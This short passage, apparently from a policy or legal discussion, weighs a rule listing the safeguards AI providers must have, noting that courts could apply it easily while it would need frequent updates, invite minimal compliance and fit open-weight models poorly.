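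If a rule listed the safeguards providers must have, courts would mostly have to decide whether a safeguard was in place, which is easier than working out what other options an attacker had. However, the list would need frequent updates, and some providers would do only what it required. The rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, because the person who runs a downloaded model without a guardrail may be the attacker.
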